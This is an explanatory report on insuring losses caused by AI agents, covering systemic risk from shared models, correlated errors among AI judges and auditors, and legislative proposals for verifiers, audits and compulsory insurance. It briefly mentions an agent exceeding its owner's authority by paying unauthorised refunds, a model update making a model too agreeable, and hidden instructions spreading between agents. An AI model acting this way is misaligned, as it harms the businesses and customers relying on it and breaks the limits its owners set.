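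A policy could cover losses that involve no attacker by defining the trigger as an agent exceeding the authority its owner gave it. The carrier would need an exact record of that authority. For the policy to cover the weekend refunds, the record would have to include a limit on the daily total or the conditions under which the agent could pay at all.

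## Why checking each system does not reveal losses shared by many

A carrier can learn from an honest audit how likely one policyholder is to suffer a loss, but not whether many policyholders will suffer one together. In the first example, 1,000 companies each had a 2% yearly chance of a loss. An auditor who examined every agent could write the same 1,000 reports whether the agents would fail separately or all at once, because each agent's chance of failure is 2% either way.

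### The risk that more policies cannot remove

Pooling works because bad luck at one company usually coincides with good luck at another. If losses are independent, the average loss per policy varies only a tenth as much for an insurer that sells 100 times as many policies.

Xu and colleagues show what happens when a shared cause is added. In their model, a year is systemic with probability q, meaning that a common fault affects every policyholder, and otherwise it is ordinary. Losses are independent within each kind of year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss tends to

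q(1 − q) × (mean loss in a systemic year − mean loss in an ordinary year)².

The proof splits the variance into two parts. As the carrier adds policies, the part that comes from luck at individual companies shrinks, but the part that comes from not knowing which kind of year it will be does not.

Suppose q is 2%, and the mean loss per policy is $50,000 in an ordinary year and $1 million in a systemic one. The overall mean is 0.98 × $50,000 + 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $69,000. As the number of policies grows, the standard deviation of the average loss tends to √(0.02 × 0.98) × $950,000, or about $133,000 per policy. In the table, one company's loss is also assumed to have a standard deviation of $200,000 in either kind of year.

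| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss if losses are independent | The same with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| 100 | $24,000 | $134,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,400 | $133,000 |

A carrier that sold 1,000 of these policies at $69,000 each would collect $69 million a year. It would pay about $50 million in an ordinary year and $1 billion in a systemic one, so it would need 49 ordinary years to save enough to cover one systemic year. The chance of a systemic year within the first ten years is 18%.

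Xu and colleagues also prove that a carrier with too few assets for a systemic year faces a yearly chance of ruin of at least about q, however many policies it sells. In this example, the carrier needs about $1 million per policy to survive such a year, and the premium leaves $931,000 of that unfunded. Holding that amount at the 6% yearly cost of capital used earlier would add about $56,000 to the price, bringing it to $125,000.

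A real fault would probably affect only the customers who use one model. If the policyholders were divided equally among three models, each with its own independent 2% chance of a shared fault, the standard deviation would fall to about $77,000. Bad years would come nearly three times as often, but would usually cost about $367,000 per policy instead of $1 million. Spreading customers across providers therefore helps, but how much depends on the number of providers and how independently their models fail.

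### Shared models, clouds and tools

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of foundation-model deployments, and that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. The 80% figure is best treated as rough because, according to the same report, nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on these three developers. A carrier's customers may also be more concentrated than the market, for example if most of them bought their agent from one vendor.

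Trout and colleagues describe several ways one cause could produce losses at many companies. An honest auditor checking the travel company's agent could miss any of them.

| Shared cause | Example | Why the audit could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | An update makes the model too agreeable | The audit took place before the update |
| Cloud service | A regional outage stops thousands of agents | The agent works well whenever it is running |
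| Common tool | A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce exposed every agent built with it to data theft | The auditor treated the tool as somebody else's product |
| New attack | Hidden instructions spread from one agent to another | Nobody knew of the attack at the time |
| Change in the law | An appeal court makes deployers liable for a type of error | The agent itself has not changed |
| Interaction between agents | Booking agents react to one another's cancellations | The auditor tested the agent alone |

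A developer can also withdraw a model. CyberCube, which models cyber catastrophes for insurers, warns that a suspended model or a provider's outage can disrupt a business in the same way as a cyber incident.

Conventional software has already caused losses of this kind. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, a disputed figure. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost businesses an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Rosanes. Insurers may have paid only a small part of that.

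Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for insurance against such events as part of a wider survey, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They mapped 55 AI threats against 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public materials. Insurers had taken some position in 461 of them. Of these, 52.7% offered cover, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% excluded the threat. The coders accepted what insurers advertised, so contracts probably cover less than this.

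Leung and colleagues conclude that dependence on a few foundation models is the only new obstacle to insurability among the cases they examined. They found no public product that covers losses that accumulate across an insurer's clients. Their survey was unlikely to find one, because all 26 items in it concern cover for businesses, and insurers normally buy protection against accumulation from reinsurers, whose contracts the survey does not include.

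They also argue that a premium high enough to cover the largest shared loss would be more than customers would pay. That depends on the size of the loss. In the example above, the premium of $125,000 is steep but perhaps affordable. If the mean loss in a systemic year were $10 million, the premium would be about $834,000 by the same calculation, which few companies would pay when they expect to lose $50,000 in an ordinary year.

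### Assessors who make the same mistakes

Assessors who are financially independent of the owner may still not be statistically independent of each other, so several of them may miss the same fault. Suppose three honest laboratories use the same test suite, and it contains no refunds in foreign currencies. An agent that gets those refunds wrong passes all three, and the three passes give a carrier no more evidence than one would. The same problem arises when one assessor tests many policyholders. AIUC runs the technical tests for every AIUC-1 certificate, so anything its tests leave out goes untested for all of them.

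Laboratories can also share errors by using similar AI models as judges, since grading thousands of transcripts by hand is expensive. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two judges accept the same false statement. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

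The table applies this to two assessors who each pass 10% of poor systems.

| Correlation between their errors | Poor systems that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

The two middle correlations come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, who used the internal activity of 15 open models to determine whether each model judged a statement true or false. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. An insurer that multiplied the two 10% rates would expect 1% of poor systems to pass both assessors, but at these correlations the true share could be three or four times as high.

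Using judges from different families did little to reduce shared errors. Two models from the same family accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another way of reading the models, the order reversed, to 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Pairs differed much more in accuracy, and their shared error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29%. When a carrier chooses a second judge, the judge's accuracy probably matters more than which company made it.

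More judges may not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Under the correction that earlier reduced 5,000 reworded test conversations to about 459, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

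Some of Kohli's questions had also divided the people, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But researchers have found similar patterns in tasks with clearer answers:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
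- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, so better judges may not be more independent ones.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended tasks, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, it almost never happened.

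These studies measured wrong answers to fixed questions, not insurance claims. If 1,000 agents misread the same baggage rule, the claims may arrive gradually as customers ask about it. A mistake shared by assessors can also harm the whole portfolio without a sudden event. Suppose every assessor misses the same flaw, so the carrier charges for a 1% annual chance of a $500,000 loss when the true chance is 3%. On 1,000 policies, it loses an average of $10 million a year until it notices, and each new policy adds to the loss.

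Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A carrier could separately ask two judges whether the agent followed the refund policy in a conversation, and then whether it broke the policy. A judge that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them, and if both judges do this, they share an error. When applied to models' text answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses cases where both judges give consistent but wrong answers, so the carrier would also need people to grade a sample of conversations.

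### How carriers limit shared losses

The simplest control is a low policy limit. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. In the earlier example, a limit of $250,000 would reduce the standard deviation per policy from $133,000 to at most $35,000. But in a systemic year, customers would each bear at least $750,000 in uninsured losses on average.

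A limit on each policy does not restrict how many policies an insurer must pay out on at once. An insurer with 1,000 policies of $25 million each could in theory owe $25 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

The Royal Gazette reports that Gallagher Re therefore advises reinsurers to build in aggregation limits, which cap the total paid for losses with a common cause. If a carrier capped one event at $100 million and 1,000 customers lost $1 million each, each would receive $100,000. A customer could not know in advance how much cover it had, because that would depend on how many others claimed.

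Carriers can also exclude losses caused by upstream providers, as Trout and colleagues recommend for as long as such losses remain uninsurable. The customer may then have nobody else to cover the loss. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the travel company paid $40,000 for its model in that period and a bad update cost it $1 million, it could recover at most $40,000 under such terms. An exclusion limited to outages would leave the carrier covering losses from a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Under a broader exclusion, the carrier would still have to prove that the loss had an upstream cause.

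Tracking exposure does not reduce the customer's cover. A carrier records which models, clouds and tools each customer uses, and limits how many customers depend on the same one. But the travel company may not know which model its vendor uses, and models with different names can have a hidden connection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Reinsurers also need to combine the records of many carriers, since ten carriers with 100 exposed customers each may all have the same reinsurer.

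Trout and colleagues also want firms such as Moody's and Verisk to build catastrophe scenarios, with estimates of the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Like terrorism scenarios, these would help more with estimating an event's cost than its frequency, and the frequency matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the standard deviation falls to $67,000 if q is 0.5% instead of 2%, and rises to $207,000 if q is 5%. Losses from interactions between agents are even harder to model, and Trout and colleagues doubt that more than 50 people worldwide study them full-time.

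Investors could take some of the risk through a catastrophe bond, on which they lose money if a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has agreed on a suitable event for AI. The length of an outage is easy to measure, for instance, but may have little to do with what insurers owe.

Checks on individual companies can reduce the damage from a shared fault even though they cannot predict one. The travel company's payment software could block further refunds once the day's total reaches a set limit, whatever the model outputs. If such controls lowered the mean loss in a systemic year from $1 million to $200,000, the standard deviation would fall from $133,000 to $21,000. An auditor can test such a control at each company without knowing what will go wrong with the model.

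### Whether the risk is manageable today

The danger is probably still limited. Trout and colleagues note that developers offer several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most companies that build applications keep a backup from another provider. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so hidden flaws have less time to cause harm. Researchers, rather than criminals, found most of the known vulnerabilities. When Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026, no universal attack on AI systems had caused a major loss.

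In its briefing for the first half of 2026, CyberCube also treated the problem as partly a future one, saying that explicit models of accumulation would become increasingly necessary if AI develops from an aid to staff into core infrastructure. But another CyberCube report refers to the accumulation exposure that AI "is already creating".

Backups protect against outages much better than against bad answers. Software can switch to another model within seconds if one stops responding, but if a model starts approving improper refunds, nothing triggers the switch until somebody notices. The lack of a major loss is weak evidence that the risk is low, because with a 2% yearly chance of a systemic event, there is a 94% chance that three years would pass without one.

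Leung and colleagues propose a more informative test. If a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses among insurers' clients without disrupting the insurance market, that would suggest the problem is smaller than Leung and colleagues think.

The risk is probably manageable now for a specialist that sells a few hundred AI policies with low limits and records which models its customers use. It is much harder to be confident that general insurers can manage it. Trout and colleagues estimate that general insurers carry most of the exposure to AI agents, as silent cover. Silent policies have no AI limits or upstream exclusions, and the insurers that sold them may never have asked which model a customer uses.

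## Who should hire the assessor: proposals in law and policy

An insurer has little power over the companies that develop foundation models, because its customers usually rent those companies' models. Legislators can make the developers accept an outside assessor, and in 2026 they enacted or proposed several ways to do so. The table compares two of these with compulsory insurance and auditors chosen by lot, both of which are still only ideas.

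| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who supervises | Who loses money if a pass was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | The licensing office | The verifier, if it loses its licence |
| Audit required by statute, as in Illinois | The developer | The developer | Nobody licenses the auditor | The auditor, only if its reputation suffers |
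| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | Insurance regulators | The insurer, up to the policy limit or its own capital |
| Auditor chosen by lot | A public body | A fund that every developer pays into | The same public body | The auditor, if it fails a re-check |

### Licensed verification organizations

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from them. Governments understand the most capable models less well than the developers do, and rules fixed in a statute soon go out of date. Private regulators could revise their tests as models change. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) accepts this reasoning but criticises the proposed system. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for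 a similar arrangement, which he compares to bank supervision.

The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, in which the private regulator is called an independent verification organization. Under such a law, a state might require that an AI model give no serious help to anyone making a biological weapon. The verifier would decide which tests could show this, run them and certify the model. If the verifier's work turned out to be poor, the state could revoke its licence.

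A developer needs some reason to seek a certificate, so the state proposals offer protection in court.

| Law or bill | Latest status | What a certificate brings |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Failed in the 2026 session | A shield from tort liability, meaning claims for harm |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-100 | In law, with a pilot from July 2027 | Weight as evidence in a civil case |
| Ohio's House Bill 628 | In committee in August 2026 | A presumption that the company is not liable |

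Under the Connecticut pilot, as CSIS describes it, the state's consumer protection department may license up to five verifiers from July 1, 2027. The state sets the goals, the verifiers write the technical criteria, and companies take part voluntarily. The University of Connecticut will then recommend whether to make the scheme permanent. Because the pilot covers AI systems in use, the travel company could join it. If a customer sued over a misquoted baggage rule, the certificate would help the company's defence, but the court could still rule against the company.

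Ohio's bill would go further. A person harmed by a certified system could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of more than ordinary carelessness: intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier, or risks the company concealed after certification.

This protection moves losses from the developer to someone else. When a carrier pays a claim, it normally takes over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. If a faulty model update cost the travel company $1 million and Ohio's presumption protected the developer, the carrier would probably recover nothing.

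A shield can also discourage safeguards that the certificate does not require. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent $3 million in expected claims. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes will buy the safeguard. But if a certificate already blocks 80% of claims, the safeguard saves the developer only $600,000, so the developer won't buy it. Connecticut's version is less likely to have this effect than the bills in California and Ohio, because it leaves the company liable.

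### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make verification compulsory for some developers. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan and three others (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Under the July text, a developer would have to retain a licensed verifier if, over 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers.

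The bill limits the developer's control. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed methods for approval. It must report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress a bad one. The government may read the unredacted report and order another assessment to reproduce the findings. But the developer still chooses its verifier, and the bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

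A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This penalty is a weak deterrent if the government learns of a bad assessment only from a catastrophe. Suppose leniency wins a verifier a client worth $5 million a year, and its licence is worth $50 million in future fees. If a lenient pass has a 1% chance each year of leading to a catastrophe, the verifier's expected loss from leniency is $500,000 a year. The government would have to detect lenient passes more than 10% of the time to make them unprofitable, so the power to repeat an assessment is more useful than the threat of revocation after a disaster.

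The July text also protects verifiers from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed causes a loss, nobody can sue them except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. A verifier that knowingly passed a dangerous model could therefore owe nothing for billions of dollars in property damage. Some protection is defensible, since few small firms would risk a lawsuit that large, and none could pay the damages. Capping damages at several times the verifier's fee would have met that concern and still left the firm with money at stake.

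*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which covers the July text, lists no liability shield for developers. It states that the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers, and it names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. By December, Trahan had revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and still relies on licensed verifiers. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version. A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would have government staff test models inside the companies, so developers could not choose their assessors. Congress had passed neither bill.

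Weil doubts that any government could supervise verifiers well. It would need experts who could challenge technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful firms, and a government with such experts would have less need for private verifiers. The objection is slightly overstated. A government would still need experts to check a sample of assessments, but fewer than it would need to carry out all of them. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have given the licensing body $100 million a year, according to CSIS. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, predicted that the July version would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office".

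CSIS, whose paper Fathom funded, replies to Weil that licensed verifiers differ from the credit-rating agencies that issuers shopped among. The state bills forbid a verifier's staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they assess. That rule removes one conflict but not the one Weil describes, since S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay its fees, and a ban on shareholdings would not have prevented that. CSIS's better reply is that an insurer relying on a verifier still has its own money at stake. The insurer can ignore verifiers it finds too lenient, provided the developer buys enough insurance for the insurer's opinion to matter.

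### Audits required by Illinois

Illinois chose a simpler arrangement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its annual outside audit as a step beyond the laws in California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers of the most computationally intensive models if the developers had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must retain an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

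The Act contains these rules on independence and access:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.
- The auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying.
- The report must disclose the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest.
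- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The first two rules set standards for auditors' independence, so CSIS is wrong to say that Illinois has none, although it is right that the state does not license auditors. The rules still do not address the most important incentive, which is to keep the developer's business. An auditor that earns the same fee whether the developer passes or fails may still lose next year's contract if the developer fails. The Act does not limit how long one auditor may serve, or require the developer to explain why it replaced one. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that gets most of its income from one developer would break the rule.

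The audit is also narrow. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, including whether it followed that framework. A developer could therefore pass by promising weak tests and running them. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is small for a company of this size.

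Both the Illinois law and the July federal text define catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An underwriter therefore cannot use these audits to estimate how often the travel company's agent will wrongly pay a refund. The audits would be more useful for judging whether a developer's controls can prevent one failure from affecting many policyholders.

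A federal requirement may arrive sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group, the SI Force, has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Weil wants the law to require AI developers to buy liability insurance, with the insurer taking the verifier's place. His argument runs as follows:

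1. A verifier that developers choose and pay gains business by being lenient, so competition between verifiers lowers standards.
2. Customers will not correct this. People who buy a toaster want it to be safe for their own sake, but an AI model may harm people who never used it.
3. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays for the mistake in claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer. Competition between insurers therefore rewards accuracy.
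4. The insurer can hire the same experts as a verifier, and those experts would then answer to someone who loses money if they are wrong.
5. The government would need to set only a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers can pay. It would not have to judge which models are safe.

Secretive developers would also pay higher premiums, because an insurer charges more when it cannot evaluate a system. Each policy would last a year and cover the whole developer. The insurer would reconsider the price if the developer undertook a major new training run or decided to let the public download a model.

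The third step depends on courts making developers pay for the harm they cause. If a victim cannot prove negligence, the insurer pays nothing, however dangerous the model was. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to spend money on lawyers than on safety. He points to no-fault liability for catastrophes, like that for nuclear accidents, as a way to make insurers concentrate on preventing harm. (Trout works at AIUC, but finished the research before he joined.)

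### Harms too large for the developer or the insurer

Weil's proposal is most attractive when a developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in harm. A $300 million safety programme would halve that chance, preventing $500 million in expected harm. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the programme would save it only $100 million (0.5% × $20 billion), and it has no financial reason to spend the $300 million.

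Now suppose that the law requires $50 billion of cover and the insurer charges the expected cost of claims. The programme reduces the premium from $500 million to $250 million. With the $100 million the developer already saved, the total benefit is $350 million, so the programme pays for itself. If the law required only $300 million of cover, about as much as OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, the total benefit would be $101.5 million. Compulsory cover changes the decision only if the required amount is very large, and insurers have so far offered nothing close to $50 billion.

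An insurer can also promise more than it can pay. If one with $5 billion in capital sells the $50 billion policy, a catastrophe would cost its owners only $5 billion, so their expected loss is about $50 million a year. They could charge $100 million, a fifth of the true cost, and still expect a profit. Regulators would have to prevent this by making the insurer hold enough capital, and to set the amount they would need an estimate of how much harm a model might cause and how many customers it might affect at once. Their job would therefore be harder than Weil's fifth step suggests.

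Weil concedes that insurers would not price the worst catastrophes correctly. He proposes public oversight of those risks, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also argues that the safeguards that prevent ordinary losses, such as security against model theft and close monitoring of agents, would largely prevent catastrophes too. His argument is plausible for cyberattacks, but it depends on which claims cost insurers most. Copyright is a leading subject of AI lawsuits, so a developer seeking a lower premium might reasonably start by licensing books, which would not help contain a dangerous model.

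### Few buyers and few insurers

Competition may not work as Weil expects, because only a handful of developers would need this cover. An insurer might lose a quarter of its premiums in this market if one of them left, so it would have its own reason to be lenient in the years before any large claim. When prices fell in cyber insurance, strict insurers risked losing customers to less demanding competitors.

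Insurers also tend to share very large risks. If 20 carriers each take 5% of a policy and rely on one of them to inspect the developer, that carrier pays for the whole inspection but saves only 5% of the losses it prevents. It still has more at stake than a verifier with no share of the loss, but much less than Weil's argument suggests.

The largest developers might avoid outside insurers. Trout expects them to use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, and points out that a captive is not independent enough to restrain its owner. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by all the AI companies it covers, in which no single company controls the board. If the industry did not form one, the government could require developers to buy cover and insurers to provide it through a joint company. A mutual's members would share losses, so they would have good reason to monitor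 one another, but they might also agree to be lenient about practices they all use.

Trout cites nuclear insurance as evidence that such bodies can price rare disasters. Insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. He says the insurers were right to within a factor of about ten. The accident record fits the insurers' estimate better than the government's, but there have been too few accidents to confirm the insurers' figure precisely.

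Weil thinks his plan is politically realistic because Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to include it, and states already require drivers to carry insurance. The amendment would also have to change the bill's liability rules, because the July text frees verifiers from most liability and Weil wants them to bear it. Developers may resist the plan too. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but an audit costs far less than insurance against a catastrophe. Of the bills before Congress in December, the SAFE AI Act would help Weil's plan most, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

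### Price-Anderson and the CSIS proposal

Nuclear power offers the main precedent for losses that no single insurer could pay. The original Price-Anderson Act put a federal guarantee above private insurance. In 1975, Congress added a layer that the industry pays for, and the scheme now works like this:

| Layer | Who pays after an accident | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
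| Retrospective assessments | The operators of every large reactor, including those not at fault | $166 million per reactor, or almost $16 billion in all |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically, because the Act caps liability | Congress decides |

The operators pay the assessments only after an accident exhausts the private insurance, and they pay in yearly instalments. Victims can therefore draw on far more money than one operator may have. The arrangement also gives each operator a financial interest in its rivals' safety, which is why Weil wants a similar one for AI. The operators did not set up an institute to inspect one another's plants until 1979, after Three Mile Island, and the accident was probably a stronger motive than the assessments.

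The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI because the industry has fewer members. Trout and colleagues sketched a version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion. The developer at fault might be bankrupt, and the others could lose customers because of the same disaster just as their payments came due. Collecting part of the money in advance would make payment more certain.

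CSIS would use a layered federal backstop of this kind as one part of a larger plan:

- **Incident data.** The standards agency NIST would collect anonymous voluntary reports and give companies some legal protection for filing them. Reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would be compulsory.
- **Insurance wording.** State and federal officials would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for carriers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
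- **Verification.** Governments would license verifiers and help the organisations that write AI standards agree on shared definitions and tests.
- **Backstop.** Congress would prepare the federal layer but activate it only once there were enough data to design it well.

CSIS puts the incident data first because the other measures depend on them. Verifiers would give insurers evidence about individual systems, the database would show how often similar systems caused harm, and the backstop would cover losses too large to insure even with this evidence. The arrangement is sensible, but it would not stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers. The database could help expose those verifiers if it recorded who had verified each system that later caused harm.

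The backstop could create moral hazard even if the government never pays, because a developer or carrier that expects a rescue may take less care. CSIS overlooks this when it says that the backstop would cost nothing if the private market turned out to be adequate and the backstop was never used. Having the industry pay first, as CSIS proposes, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The law would also need to define the event that triggers the backstop. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion in losses. CSIS therefore wants Congress to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be, and which official decides.

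### Changing how private auditors are chosen and paid

A legislature could keep private auditors but adopt rules like those tested in Gujarat. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund. A public body would assign qualified auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee, and have other auditors repeat some of their work.

The law that the Illinois General Assembly passed already requires every large developer to pay a share of the state's costs for administering it. The legislature could add audit fees to that charge and let the state's agency appoint the auditors. Federal regulators could similarly use their power under the July FRONTIER text to order repeat assessments, as long as they did not let the developer's usual verifier check its own work.

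A lottery works less well when there are few auditors. With three firms in the draw, an auditor has a one-in-three chance of returning to the same developer the next year. Its staff may also hope to get jobs with that developer. Some developers would reasonably object to an auditor that also had access to a competitor's secrets, so the rules would have to let them reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest. If they could reject any auditor without giving a reason, they would soon regain control of the choice.

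Carriers could create a smaller version without legislation. They could jointly pay for a laboratory, assign its staff to applicants, and share the results, much as fire insurers once paid for Underwriters Laboratories. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not from the ban on boycotts. So carriers could probably share the laboratory's reports, but agreeing to refuse cover to every developer that refused its assessment might be illegal.
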